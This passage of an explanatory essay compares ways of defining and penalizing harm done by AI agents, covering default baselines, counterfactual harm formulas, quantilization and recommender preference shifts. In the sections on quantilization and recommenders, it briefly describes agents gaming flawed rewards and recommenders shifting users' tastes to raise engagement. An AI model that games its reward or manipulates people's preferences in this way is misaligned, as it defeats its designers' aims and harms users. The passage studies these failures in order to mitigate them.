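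In Immerman's version of the case, a person who is supposed to be watching their niece at the beach ignores her, and she drowns. Immerman says this is extremely bad but drowning her would be worse, and that calling only the second a harm preserves the difference. Krakovna similarly argues that the baseline for AI agents should represent what happens by default, not what ought to happen. The baseline is meant to filter out effects the agent did not cause, so that the agent has no reason to interfere with them. Specifying what ought to happen usually requires human input for each new environment, which researchers who design impact penalties are trying to avoid. On this view, if someone dies while an agent is switched off, the death is not part of the agent's impact.

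This division of labor makes sense, but the label "harm" affects what the agent does. Richens and colleagues propose that an agent should maximize

*V* = *U* − λ × harm,

where *U* is well-being and λ sets how much extra weight harm gets. Suppose the robot can save the swimmer only by knocking over a bystander, whose well-being would fall from 100 to 60. The swimmer's well-being is 100 if saved and 0 if not. Take *U* as the sum for both people, add up the harm to each, and set λ at 2. With inaction as the baseline, the rescue scores 160 − 2 × 40 = 80. Staying put scores 100, because the drowning doesn't count as harm. The robot lets the swimmer die.

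One solution is to make the rescue the baseline, using a default policy that includes the robot's duty. Staying put then scores 100 − 2 × 100 = −100 and the rescue scores 160, so the robot attempts the rescue. But the bystander's injury no longer counts as harm, for the same reason that the injury to the dog doesn't count under a baseline of proper conduct. If a slightly slower route would save the swimmer without hurting anyone, the robot would have less reason to look for it.

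Krakovna's approach would keep the same baseline and put the duty into the robot's task reward. Any bonus above 20 for saving the swimmer makes the robot go in, and the bystander's injury still counts against it. But somebody has to think of the duty beforehand and decide how large the bonus should be.

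## A default policy as the baseline

Many duties are already written down, such as hospital treatment protocols and pilots' checklists. A designer can use rules like these as the default policy and measure harm against what would have happened if they had been followed. A clerk who keeps golf clubs that a customer has paid for does harm on this baseline, and so does a robot lifeguard that watches a swimmer drown. The approach also works for a car at highway speed, where "doing nothing" has no clear meaning but people largely agree on what a competent driver does.

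Richens and colleagues have worked out this approach in detail. The default can be a single action, a policy that varies with the circumstances, or a random choice between actions. The user can also restrict the comparison to certain causal paths.

### The formula in full

The formula given earlier for harm was a shortened one. In full, the harm done by an action is

*h*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = the sum over all *y*\* of P(*y*\* | *a*, *x*, *y*) × max(0, *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y*\*) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)).

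Here *a* is what the agent did, *x* is the situation it acted in, and *y* is what happened. The default action is *ā*, and *y*\* is an outcome the default might have led to. P(*y*\* | *a*, *x*, *y*) is the probability that the default would have led to *y*\* for the same person, given everything known about the case, including how it turned out. *U* is how well off the person is. The "max" turns every gain into a zero, so a chance that the person did better than under the default can't cancel out a chance that they did worse. The expected harm before acting is the average of *h* over the outcomes the action might have.

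Richens and colleagues model each patient in the earlier two-treatment example with three independent facts. Half of the patients would recover without treatment, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% have a fatal allergy to treatment 2. *U* is 1 if the patient survives and 0 if the patient dies.

If the default is no treatment, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2, as before. For a patient who has died on treatment 2, the harm is 0.5, because half of the allergic patients would have recovered untreated.

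If treatment 1 is the default, a doctor who withholds it harms everyone who would have died untreated but would have responded to the drug, which is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of the patients. Withholding the drug does no harm if the default is no treatment. The other entries in this table follow from the same model.

| What the doctor does | Survival | Harm if the default is no treatment | Harm if the default is treatment 1 | Harm if the default is treatment 2 |
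|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 |

### When the default makes no difference

Suppose a patient's utility is *d* higher than it would have been under the default, where *d* may be negative. The benefit is max(0, *d*) and the harm is max(0, −*d*). One of these is always zero, and the first minus the second is always *d*. Averaging over all the possibilities gives

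expected benefit − expected harm = expected *U* of the action − expected *U* of the default.

Treatment 2, for example, has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1 compared with no treatment. The difference of 0.3 equals the increase in survival from 50% without treatment to 80% with it.

The last term in the equation is the same whatever the agent does, so changing the default shifts every action's score by the same amount and doesn't affect the ranking of actions. An agent that maximizes expected utility can ignore the choice of baseline, because it gives a unit of harm the same weight as a unit of benefit. The baseline matters when a designer gives harm extra weight or sets a limit on it, such as a rule against any treatment with an expected harm above 0.05.

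### Giving harm extra weight

The harm-penalized objective, *V* = *U* − λ × harm, does the first of these. By the identity above, maximizing *V* is the same as maximizing benefit − (1 + λ) × harm. If λ is 2, as in the lifeguard example, the agent does one unit of harm only if it expects more than three units of benefit.

With λ at 1 and no treatment as the default, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7, so the agent picks the drug that never kills anyone. If the default is instead treatment 2, as set by the hospital's protocol, treatment 2 scores 0.8 and treatment 1 scores 0.64. The agent's aversion to harm now leads it to pick the drug that can cause a fatal allergic reaction. Because the two drugs have the same survival rate, any λ above zero produces this reversal.

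Richens and colleagues use an investment example to show how a harm penalty differs from ordinary caution. Alice puts $80 into the stock market. Her return is normally distributed with mean $100 and standard deviation $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number up to 20, make a trade that is certain to add $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80.

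An assistant that maximizes the expected return multiplies Alice's investment by 20. Her expected return is then $2,000, but she loses $2,000 if she would otherwise have lost $100. A risk-averse assistant, which subtracts a penalty for variance, multiplies by less as the penalty rises. Once the multiple is down to 1.6, it cancels the investment instead. It never makes the clever trade, however risk-averse it is, even though the trade leaves Alice $10 better off whatever the market does. This is because the variance penalty includes the market's swings, which the assistant did not cause and the trade does not remove.

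A harm-averse assistant whose default is to leave the investment alone has no such problem. The trade does no harm, so the assistant makes it if λ is at least about 12. At a λ of 10, harm counts eleven times as much as benefit, but multiplying by 20 scores about $417, compared with $110 for the trade, because its expected harm is only about $158. A harm penalty evidently does little to limit gambling when the odds are good. The choice of default matters here too. At a λ of 20, the assistant makes the trade if the default is to leave the investment alone, but cancels the investment if the default is to cancel it.

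Richens and colleagues' other illustration uses a published model, fitted to data from randomized trials, of how much symptoms improve at each daily dose of the antipsychotic aripiprazole. The default is a dose of zero. The average improvement is greatest at 19.3 mg a day, but with λ at 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. One dose below the peak halves the expected harm and reduces the average improvement by 0.2%, while a lower dose cuts the harm by 90% and the improvement by 2%. Harm falls much faster than improvement because the average improvement is almost flat near its peak, while the variation in responses keeps growing with the dose.

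In this model, fewer than 1% of patients do worse at 19.3 mg than they would on no drug, so it takes a large penalty, here a λ of 100, to move the dose much. The model also measures utility by symptoms alone, so a patient whose symptoms improve a little but who has terrible side effects counts as unharmed. The 17.3 mg dose is therefore not medical advice.

In both examples the agent makes a single decision. For a course of treatment, Richens and colleagues suggest subtracting λ × harm from the reward at every step. The default at each step is what the standard rules prescribe for the patient's current condition, so the branching point moves forward with every dose and the baseline includes any damage from earlier doses. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also counts harm step by step, but doesn't use standard rules as the default. It compares an action with one that does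 worse on average, and measures the share of people for whom the action that is better on average turns out worse.

### What outcomes can't reveal

Richens and colleagues prove that no method of penalizing bad outcomes without a causal model is safe in all circumstances. Such methods include penalizing a death after treatment 2 more than a death after treatment 1, and training the agent on feedback from doctors who dislike treatment 2. Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. Maximizing *V* never leads to a strictly harmful action. But any objective that depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome will favor a strictly harmful action under some change in circumstances, even if the agent retrains afterward.

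Two invented hospitals illustrate the idea behind the proof. In both, half of untreated patients recover, and 80% of patients on a new drug survive. In the first hospital, the 20% who die on the drug would have died anyway, while in the second, they would all have lived without it. An older drug also has 80% survival and causes harm of 0.1 in both hospitals. Because the two hospitals have identical survival statistics, an objective based on outcomes must rank the two drugs the same way in both. Choosing the new drug does needless harm in the second hospital, and choosing the older drug does needless harm in the first.

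The theorem assumes that outcomes matter enough to the patient that, for the default and at least two other actions, the best result of each is better than the worst result of the others. This is a mild restriction, which excludes, for example, a patient who would rather die treated than survive untreated. The proof also excludes the default from the actions the agent can choose. Otherwise the theorem would fail for an objective that rewarded the agent only for following the default, because the default does no harm by definition and such an objective would never favor a strictly harmful action. The theorem establishes that a bad change in circumstances exists, but not that one is likely.

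I think the bigger issue is that the harm-averse agent chooses correctly in both hospitals because the theorem assumes it has the right causal model of each. The survival statistics can't be used to determine that model, since they are the same in both places. A harm penalty wouldn't help an agent that had to learn from those statistics alone.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the true model will often be unknown, and suggest using the highest level of harm that the data allow. In the simple case of treatment or no treatment, this is the smaller of two numbers, the share who recover untreated and the share who die when treated. For both of the original treatments, these shares are 0.5 and 0.2, so the cautious estimate is 0.2 for each, and the agent can no longer tell the harmless treatment from the harmful one. If λ is above 1.5, it gives neither drug, and half of the patients die.

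Outsiders can partly check what an AI believes about harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* proves that observing an AI's behavior narrows down how much harm it expects from a decision, relative to a default. The estimate is approximate, and the AI's beliefs may themselves be wrong.

Critics have also questioned whether preferences about harm are coherent, partly because rankings by harm can form a cycle. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) defend these preferences in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. If we describe each option by what would happen under all the alternatives, not just by what does happen, then maximizing expected utility satisfies the usual axioms of rational choice, even when the utility includes an aversion to harm. If we describe options only by their actual outcomes, the same preferences can depend on which other options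 were available.

Koch and colleagues also provide axioms for "additive" utilities, which we can identify from data without a full causal model. An additive utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each alternative's outcome. The harm penalty isn't additive because it depends on a combination of outcomes, that the patient died and would have lived under the default. So a designer can be averse to harm without being irrational, but still needs a causal model.

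### Staying close to the default

A default policy can also restrain an agent without anyone working out a counterfactual. Jessica Taylor, a researcher who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to do this called quantilization, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains in plain terms. The agent starts with a base distribution of actions, such as how often a human would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top portion of that distribution. An agent that picks from the top 10% is called a 0.1-quantilizer.

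Such an agent is never more than 10 times as likely as the default to take any particular action. Its expected damage is therefore at most 10 times the default's, even for kinds of damage that nobody thought to measure. Suppose nurses choose a dangerous dose one time in 10,000. A 0.1-quantilizer with the nurses' choices as its default would choose one at most one time in 1,000. A maximizer has no such limit, and if a flaw in its objective gives the dangerous dose the highest score, it will choose that dose every time.

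*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out when this guarantee holds. If all we know about the unmeasured effects is that they are acceptable on average under the default and that there is an upper limit on how good they can be, no other strategy has a better guarantee than quantilization. Without this limit, the default's ordinary actions might do enough unnoticed good to make up for rare disasters, and a quantilizer could lose that good while keeping the disasters. If the unmeasured effects have no limit in either direction, only imitating the default is safe.

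Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, the aim was to move a hopping robot forward, but the reward was for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximize the reward leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better at the real aim than the maximizers in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation of human players, a 0.01-quantilizer did clearly better with the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task in which the guarantee applied in theory.

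MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly when they make repeated decisions. The factor of 10 applies to each decision, so over three decisions a disastrous sequence can become 1,000 times as likely as under the default. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions but has to assume a kind of independence between costs. A looser version of the same idea is already common. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models, penalizes a model for drifting from a base policy, as a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* points out.

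Quantilization draws actions from the default but doesn't compare outcomes with it, so it can't determine whether anyone was harmed. Its guarantee also depends on how good the default is. A limit of ten times the damage a careful nurse would do may be tolerable, but the same multiple for a reckless nurse probably isn't.

### The allergic patient

Beckers and colleagues object that, on this definition, an agent that takes the default action can never do harm. They imagine a doctor who prescribes a medicine that sets off a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. They say the doctor clearly harmed the patient, even though prescribing the medicine was right. But the obvious default is to follow the guidelines, as the doctor did, so the prescription is its own baseline and counts as harmless under this definition.

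Richens and colleagues reply that asking whether the medicine harmed the patient requires a different default, because people who ask this want to know what the medicine did, regardless of what the guidelines required. They say the right comparison is with no treatment, which shows that the medicine did harm the patient. They add that they claimed only that an action is not harmful compared with itself, which is trivially true, and never that default actions are harmless.

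This is a good defense of the definition for someone investigating the death. The investigator can compare the outcome with no treatment to find out what the drug did, then with the guidelines to find out whether the doctor was negligent, and the two answers don't conflict. But an agent's designer can't rely on a second comparison afterwards, because the objective needs a default before the patient arrives. If that default is a guideline recommending treatment 2, the agent's aversion to harm makes it prefer the drug that can cause a fatal allergic reaction, as described above.

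The designer could measure each action against every available alternative and keep the largest harm. Richens and colleagues reject this because treatment 1 would then count as harming the 16% of patients who die on it but would have survived on treatment 2. Doctors would normally say that treatment 1 was less effective for those patients, not that it harmed them. Richens and colleagues say that the quantitative definition of harm in *Quantifying Harm* (2022), by Beckers and colleagues, has this result. That paper criticizes Richens and colleagues in turn, and argues that the problems with their approach carry over when harm becomes a matter of degree.

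A more modest fix is to subtract two penalties, one measured against no treatment and one against the guideline. If the guideline recommends treatment 2 and both penalties have a λ of 1, treatment 1 scores 0.64 and treatment 2 scores 0.70, so the agent still chooses treatment 2, the dangerous drug. Doubling the weight on the no-treatment penalty lowers treatment 2's score to 0.60, and the agent switches to treatment 1. This can work, but the designer has to choose two defaults instead of one and decide how much each kind of harm matters.

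### Who chooses the default

Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to the practitioner and regard this freedom as a strength. They compare it to the choice of a control group in a trial, which the definition of a treatment effect doesn't specify either. Beckers and colleagues, who use a default level of well-being instead of a default action, also decline to give a general method for choosing the default, and say that reasonable people can disagree.

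The comparison with a trial is only partly fair. Anyone who reads a trial report can see what the control group received and object if it was a poor choice, but a patient whose insulin pump runs on a harm penalty will probably never learn what the default was. The practitioner may also be the company that sells the pump, which has an interest in a default that is easy to beat.

The choice often involves a moral judgment too. Richens and colleagues describe the default as a baseline for comparison, not as the morally preferable action. Yet they chose the default for Alice, the golf shop clerk, by looking at her obligations. People who disagree about an agent's obligations will then also disagree about how much harm it did.

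Medicine is probably the field best suited to a default policy, because professional bodies publish treatment guidelines that neither the agent nor the company that built it can quietly rewrite. A general-purpose assistant has far less guidance, since nobody has written a protocol for most of the things people ask it to do. A developer could try to learn the default from records of how people have acted, but those records may eventually include the agent's own conduct.

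Even a well-chosen default can go out of date. Suppose the guideline still recommends treatment 2, with its 80% survival rate, when a new drug arrives that saves 95% of patients. If deaths on the new drug are unrelated to allergy to treatment 2, then 4% of all patients would die on the new drug but survive on treatment 2, and 19% would survive on the new drug but die on treatment 2. An agent with a λ of 3 would switch to the new drug. At a λ of 4 or more, including the 100 used in the dosing example, it would keep giving treatment 2 until somebody revised the guideline.

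## The expected course of events as the baseline

Most dealings between people have no written protocol, but people still know roughly what to expect from each other. An expected-course baseline compares what happened with those expectations. "Expected" can mean either what is forecast to happen or what a person can reasonably count on. The two usually agree, but not for a train that runs late four days out of five. A sensible commuter forecasts a late train but is still entitled to one that runs on time. When the train is late again, the commuter is worse off relative to the timetable but not relative to the forecast.

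In the insulin pump example, the 68 that the doctors wrote down at admission was a forecast, so it left out anything they didn't foresee. Suppose the patient catches an infection in the second week that would lower the score by 6 points under anyone's care. A forecaster who knew about it would have predicted 62. The actual score of 65 counts as a harm of 3 points measured against the original forecast, but as a benefit of 3 points measured against the corrected one. The counterfactual baselines avoid this problem because the infection occurs in both the actual and the counterfactual cases.

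What a person can reasonably count on depends less on prediction and more on customs, promises and roles.

### The waiter's tip

Beckers and colleagues illustrate this with Batman, who thinks about tipping his waiter but decides to keep the money. If he hadn't, he would have left the tip, and the waiter would be better off. It sounds right to say that Batman harmed the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and almost always get one, but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip.

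The act, the outcome and the alternative are the same in both restaurants, so there is harm in both under the bare counterfactual test and in neither under the inaction baseline. Only a baseline that includes local custom can distinguish the two cases. By the same reasoning, Robin could complain about not getting the golf clubs if he were Batman's long-serving caddy and had received a new set every season.

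"Expected" can mean what someone predicts or what someone can count on, and the two meanings give different answers about a regular customer in New York who never tips. The waiter predicts no tip from this customer and gets none. If the baseline is the prediction, this customer never does harm by not tipping, but a generous regular who forgets once does. If the baseline is what a waiter can count on, both do harm. The second baseline is surely better for judging conduct, since the first falls as a person's conduct worsens.

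### Three conditions for harm

Beckers and colleagues represent expectations as a number, the default utility *d*. Outcomes have utilities from 0 to 1, and an outcome can count as a harm only if its utility is below *d*. When people disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life, Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about *d*. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which sets out a framework for making AI systems reliable, adopts a similar definition of harm and describes the default as the expected or "normal" utility in the situation.

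Suppose an agent did *x*, and the outcome was *o*. The act harmed the person if it meets the first two of these conditions, and strictly harmed them if it meets all three for the same alternative:

1. The person ended up below the default: *u*(*o*) < *d*.
2. For some alternative act *x*′ and some better outcome *o*′, doing *x* rather than *x*′ caused *o* rather than *o*′, where *u*(*o*) < *u*(*o*′).
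3. The alternative would not really have left the person even worse off: *u*(*o*) ≤ *u*(*o*″), where *o*″ is what would have happened if the agent had done *x*′.

Under the first condition, the customer in Europe did no harm. The second condition is needed because the default sometimes cannot be reached. Suppose surgery can give a dying patient some relief but not a cure. If the default is full health, the patient is below it even after a successful operation. But the surgeon did no harm, because the patient would have died without the operation.

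It may seem odd that *o*′ and *o*″ can differ, since both follow from the same alternative act. They can differ because the definition uses a special notion of causation. The ordinary test is that *x* caused *o* if *o* would not have happened but for *x*. Beckers and colleagues use a broader definition from Halpern's work, called actual causation, which also has three parts:

- Both *x* and *o* happened.
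- There is some set of other facts, possibly empty, such that if we hold those facts as they actually were and replace *x* with *x*′, the outcome becomes *o*′.
- Nothing in *x* is superfluous, so no smaller part of it would pass the test alone.

In symbols, the second part requires variables *W* whose actual values are *w*, such that setting *X* to *x*′ while keeping *W* at *w* gives *O* = *o*′. We can choose which facts to hold fixed, but they must keep their actual values. If we hold none fixed, this is the same as the ordinary test.

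### The heart attack and the cannonball

Holding facts fixed is meant to solve the problem of preemption. In an example from Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later his body is hit by a flaming cannonball that would have killed him. As with Perry's two fires, the counterfactual comparative account therefore implies that the heart attack did not harm him.

Beckers and colleagues model the case with true-or-false variables. *H* is the heart attack, *C* is the cannonball hitting him, *S* is dying of the heart attack, *K* is the cannonball killing him, and *D* is his death. The equations are

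*S* = *H*,  *K* = *C* and not *S*,  *D* = *S* or *K*.

In fact, *H*, *C*, *S* and *D* are true and *K* is false. If we remove the heart attack and let everything else follow, *K* becomes true and Batman still dies. But the cannonball did not actually kill him, so we may hold *K* at false while removing the heart attack. He then lives, so the heart attack caused his death. If the default is being alive, the heart attack also harmed him. The harm is strict because the cannonball would have left him no worse off than the heart attack did.

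The result depends on how detailed the model is. If its only variables were the heart attack, the cannonball and the death, there would be nothing useful to hold fixed, and the heart attack would not count as a cause. Beckers and colleagues accept that people can dispute the choice of variables, but argue that a causal model at least forces people to do so openly.

In a military example with the same structure, a drone has to decide whether to bomb one of two neighboring camps. One holds refugees, and the other holds rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone can't tell which is which, and bombs the refugees by mistake. They would all have died anyway, but it is hard to deny that the drone harmed them.

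Preemption also changes the measured harm in the earlier drug example. Richens and colleagues put the harm of treatment 2 at 0.1, leaving out the patients who would have died untreated. *Quantifying Harm* counts all of the 20% of patients who die from the treatment, because the drug killed them before the disease could.

### The car and the fence

Beckers and colleagues also consider the self-driving car that steers into a safety fence and injures Bob, its driver. Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence, and 0 if it hits the stationary car ahead. The manufacturer has given the car two options in this situation, to carry on or to steer into the fence.

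Suppose the default is that Bob is unhurt, so *d* = 1. His actual utility of 0.5 is below that. To test for causation, we hold fixed the fact that his car did not hit the stationary one, and replace steering with carrying on. Bob is then unhurt, so steering caused his utility to be 0.5 rather than 1, and the car harmed him. The comparison is strange, because in it the car drives straight at an obstacle without hitting it. The third condition uses what would really have happened if the car had carried on. Bob's utility would have been 0, so the harm was not strict. The manufacturer can say that the car harmed Bob but was justified in doing so.

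Bob says the car had a third option, which was to alert him. If he is right that he would have swerved around the obstacle, alerting him leads to a utility of 1 without holding anything fixed. The case then meets all three conditions, and the harm is strict. The two sides can agree on the utilities and the default and still disagree about which options to count. The manufacturer shouldn't get to settle this alone, because it chose which options to build into the car. If only those counted, a manufacturer could avoid findings of strict harm by building in fewer options.

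A similar question arises for Shiffrin's rescuer, who breaks a person's arm while saving them from drowning. If the only choices were to break the arm or let the person drown, the rescuer did no harm. If a gentler rescue was possible, the answer depends on the default. The rescuer did harm if the default is being safe and unhurt, but not if the default is drowning.

### How far below the default

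The three conditions show only whether there was harm. *Quantifying Harm* measures the amount as

harm = max(0, min(*d*, *u*(*o*′)) − *u*(*o*)),

using whichever alternative gives the largest result. The shortfall counts only up to the default, and only up to what the agent could have brought about.

Suppose Alice's restaurant bill is $100, and the utility of a tip is its size in dollars divided by 100. The custom is to tip 20%, so the default utility is 0.2. Alice has only $5 in cash, the restaurant takes only cash tips, and there is no cash machine nearby. If she leaves the $5, she does no harm, because she could not have done better. If she leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she had $30, any tip of $20 or more would do no harm, though the waiter would prefer all $30.

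The default can also depend on what someone is used to. Suppose a medicine keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery cures 98% of patients, for a utility of 1, and kills the other 2%. If the default is full health, the medicine's expected harm is 0.49, because it denies 98% of patients a cure that would add 0.5. The surgery's expected harm is 0.01, because the 2% who die would have had 0.5 on the medicine, so an agent that minimizes expected harm would choose surgery. But if the patient has taken the medicine for years and regards 0.5 as normal, *Quantifying Harm* suggests a default of 0.5. The medicine then does no harm, so the same agent would keep the patient on it.

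*Quantifying Harm* presents this as an advantage because it captures the idea that we should not gamble with something good enough. Many patients do feel this way. But surgery still has an expected utility of 0.98, almost twice that of the medicine, and only what the patient was used to has changed. An agent's designer might reasonably ask whether the patient had accepted the condition or just given up hope.

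A single number may also be too precise for a social custom, so *Quantifying Harm* allows the default to be a range. If guests at a child's birthday party usually bring presents worth $15 to $20, then a cheaper present is a harm, a more expensive one is a benefit, and one within that range is neither.

### Harm along chosen paths

Richens and colleagues handle preemption differently. They keep the default-action formula but let the user choose which causal paths to include when calculating what the default action would have caused. Variables off those paths still respond to what the agent actually did.

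In their example, Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs just before Eve would have robbed him. Alice's action affects Bob directly, and also through Eve, who holds back because Alice has already robbed him. To measure the harm, we suppose that Alice did not rob Bob. If we include both paths, Eve robs him instead, so the total harm is 0. If we leave out the path through Eve, she still holds back and Bob keeps his clubs, so the direct harm of Alice's robbery is 1 if the clubs are worth 1 to him.

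Two further cases show why Richens and colleagues want both measures. In the first, Bob has $2, and Eve is about to steal all of it. Alice, a less effective thief, steals $1 first, which deters Eve. In the second, Eve has captured Bob and is about to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to stop her, so she shoots Bob to give him a painless death. Both cases have the same equations, with an outcome of 2 if neither woman acts, 1 if Alice acts and 0 if only Eve acts. Alice's act has a direct harm of 1 and a total harm of 0 in both cases, yet people tend to say that the thief harmed Bob and the shooter did not.

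Richens and colleagues conclude that no single formula can give both verdicts. They use direct harm for the thief and total harm for the shooter, who fired because of how the shot would affect what Eve did. If the default is 2 in both cases, the three conditions don't separate them either, because each counts as harm but not strict harm. Beckers and colleagues could clear the shooter by lowering the default to 1, on the grounds that a painless death was the best Bob could hope for.

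Separating the paths is useful to doctors because a drug can help with a disease while its side effects do damage. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) defines direct and indirect harm for populations as the share of people who are worse off through each path. For a toxic drug, direct harm is the share of patients who would be worse off on the drug even if toxicity stayed at its level under standard care. Indirect harm is the share who are worse off because of the change in toxicity.

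These shares don't add up to the total. Suppose the drug's direct effect hurts half the patients and its side effects exactly cancel the damage, while in the other half the side effects do the damage and the direct effect cancels it. Nobody is worse off overall, but the direct and indirect shares are both 50%. Even a randomized trial can't measure these shares exactly, because it never shows how the same patient would do under two different combinations of drug and toxicity. Yan and colleagues can only calculate a range for each share, and even then they must assume that the researchers have measured everything that affects both toxicity and health.

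### The officer on the riverbank

Beckers and colleagues object that the choice of paths gives whoever builds the model another way to get the result they want. In the car case, steering into the fence has a direct harm of 0.5 and a total harm of 0 compared with carrying on, so Bob's lawyer would argue for the first figure and the manufacturer for the second. Richens and colleagues defend this freedom, as they defend the free choice of default, by comparing it to the choices researchers make when they measure a treatment's effect. That is a good reason to report both numbers, but a harm penalty still has to use one of them or weigh them against each other.

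In return, Richens and colleagues argue that under the causal definition, some harmless choices count as harmful. A soldier is drowning in a river, and his officer stands on the bank with a duty to save him if possible. There are two enemy snipers. The first will shoot the soldier only if the officer attempts a rescue, and the second only if he doesn't. The officer stays put, and the second sniper kills the soldier.

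The officer could not have saved the soldier. But if we hold fixed the fact that the first sniper did not fire and imagine a rescue attempt, the second sniper has no reason to fire and the soldier lives. Staying put therefore counts as a cause of the death. The default utility must be higher than the utility of being dead, since otherwise the second sniper did no harm either. So the officer counts as having harmed the soldier. The third condition does not prevent this result, because the soldier would also have died after a rescue attempt.

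This table applies both approaches. The default utility is the utility of the best outcome in each case, and the default actions are no heart attack, carrying on, no theft and a rescue attempt.

| Case | Total harm | Direct harm | Three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack just before the cannonball | 0 | 1 | Strict harm |
| Car hits the fence, with no option to alert Bob | 0 | 0.5 | Harm, not strict |
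| Alice steals $1 before Eve can steal $2 | 0 | 1 | Harm, not strict |
| Officer stays on the bank | 0 | 0 | Strict harm |

In the 2024 version of their paper, Beckers and colleagues respond with a simpler case. An officer can order two soldiers to shoot someone, but one of them is a spy who will do the opposite of whatever the officer orders, so the victim dies either way. It sounds right to say that the officer caused the death if he gives the order, but much less right if he refrains. Norms about giving such orders might explain the difference. Because the puzzle concerns causation in general, Beckers and colleagues set it aside.

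That is reasonable in a paper about harm, but it doesn't help a designer who has to use the definition now. If a robot in the first officer's position attempts the rescue, the first sniper kills the soldier. If we hold fixed what either sniper did, the soldier would still have drowned without the attempt, so the attempt did not cause his death. Staying put counts as harm and the attempt doesn't, so a harm-averse robot would go into the river for a rescue that can't succeed.

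Richens and colleagues also object to the default itself. Bob has $1. Alice steals $*K* from him by hacking his credit card, and a colleague who feels sorry for him gives him the same amount. Bob ends up with $1, which is exactly what he could count on, so the first condition implies that Alice did no harm. The definition gives the right amount of harm only if the default is at least 1 + *K*, but what Bob can count on shouldn't rise with the size of the theft. If the default action is instead that Alice doesn't steal, the direct harm is *K*.

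The default utility also belongs to the person affected. Suppose Eve robs Bob, but would not have dared to if Alice had given him a golf club, which she had no obligation to do. If Bob's default utility is high enough for Eve's robbery to count as harm, Alice's decision to keep the club counts as harm too. Bob could count on Eve to leave him alone but not on Alice to give him a present. His default utility can't reflect this difference, whereas default actions can, because each woman has her own.

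Actual causation can also be hard to compute, because checking for it means searching through alternative acts and sets of facts to hold fixed, and the number of sets doubles with each added variable. Beckers and colleagues expect most models of harm to be small enough for this not to matter. Richens and colleagues doubt it, since even their simple drug-dosing model allows infinitely many doses. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* uses a simpler causal measure for an AI's own model of the world. It considers cases where the baseline decision turned out harmlessly, and measures what the AI would expect a different decision to have led to. This is easier to compute because it requires no search for facts to hold fixed, but it can't detect the harm in Batman's heart attack.

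### What people would have come to want

In some areas, no custom establishes what people can count on, and a forecast may be the only baseline available. For example, recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos people see, respond to people's tastes but also change them. Training a system to keep people engaged over the long term gives it an incentive to shift their tastes toward whatever is easiest to satisfy. Nobody is clearly entitled to have particular tastes next year, so it is hard to say which shifts are harmful.

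*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares the preference shifts that a recommender causes with "natural preference shifts", the changes that would have happened without its influence. Ideally, these would be the changes in someone who knew about all the available content and had full control over how their tastes developed. No such person exists, so the paper substitutes someone who sees items chosen at random.

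The researchers estimate this natural course from records of what a system showed people and what they picked. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers assume a rule for how people choose and train a neural network to estimate each person's preferences at each step, until its estimates predict the next pick. They then simulate the future by having a random recommender offer some items, using the model to simulate the person's pick, adding that pick to the person's history, and repeating the process. Many such runs give an estimate of how people's tastes would have changed.

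Carroll and colleagues score a recommender by taking the items people picked under it and calculating how engaging those items would have been to the same people with their natural preferences. Suppose a system gets someone hooked on gambling videos that they would otherwise have found dull. The videos score well on the person's current preferences and badly on their natural ones, and the difference measures how far the system has shifted their preferences.

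In simulated tests, a recommender trained only for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on current preferences and −1.09 on natural ones. Carroll and colleagues trained a second recommender to do well on current, natural and initial preferences together, which adds a status quo baseline to the natural one. It scored 5.28 on current preferences and 4.57 on natural ones, so engagement was about 30% lower but people stayed much closer to their natural course. Training entirely inside the learned model of users worked almost as well, with scores of 5.48 and 4.43.

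The estimates were less reliable than the rankings. For the recommender trained only for engagement, the learned model estimated a score of 2.05 on natural preferences, when the true figure was −1.09. It still ranked that system below the penalized one, which is enough for choosing between them but not for deciding how much harm a system did. The researchers could check the estimates only because they had created the users. With real people, there would be no true figure to compare with. They had also designed the simulation to reward manipulation.

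A random feed also differs from no feed, because it changes people's tastes too. In the main simulation, it moved them in the opposite direction from the engagement-driven recommenders. Carroll and colleagues use the natural course as one example of a "safe" shift, and treat a large departure from it as a reason to investigate, not as proof of harm. They accept that this will penalize some harmless systems. For example, if a recommender introduces someone to jazz, and they come to love it but would never have found it at random, it has moved them away from their natural course just as the gambling videos do.

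## Doing without a counterfactual baseline

Someone has to choose and then estimate the natural course of a person's tastes, just as with the other counterfactual baselines. Several philosophers would avoid choosing such a baseline at all, and some statisticians think the data can't support these estimates.

### Causing a bad state

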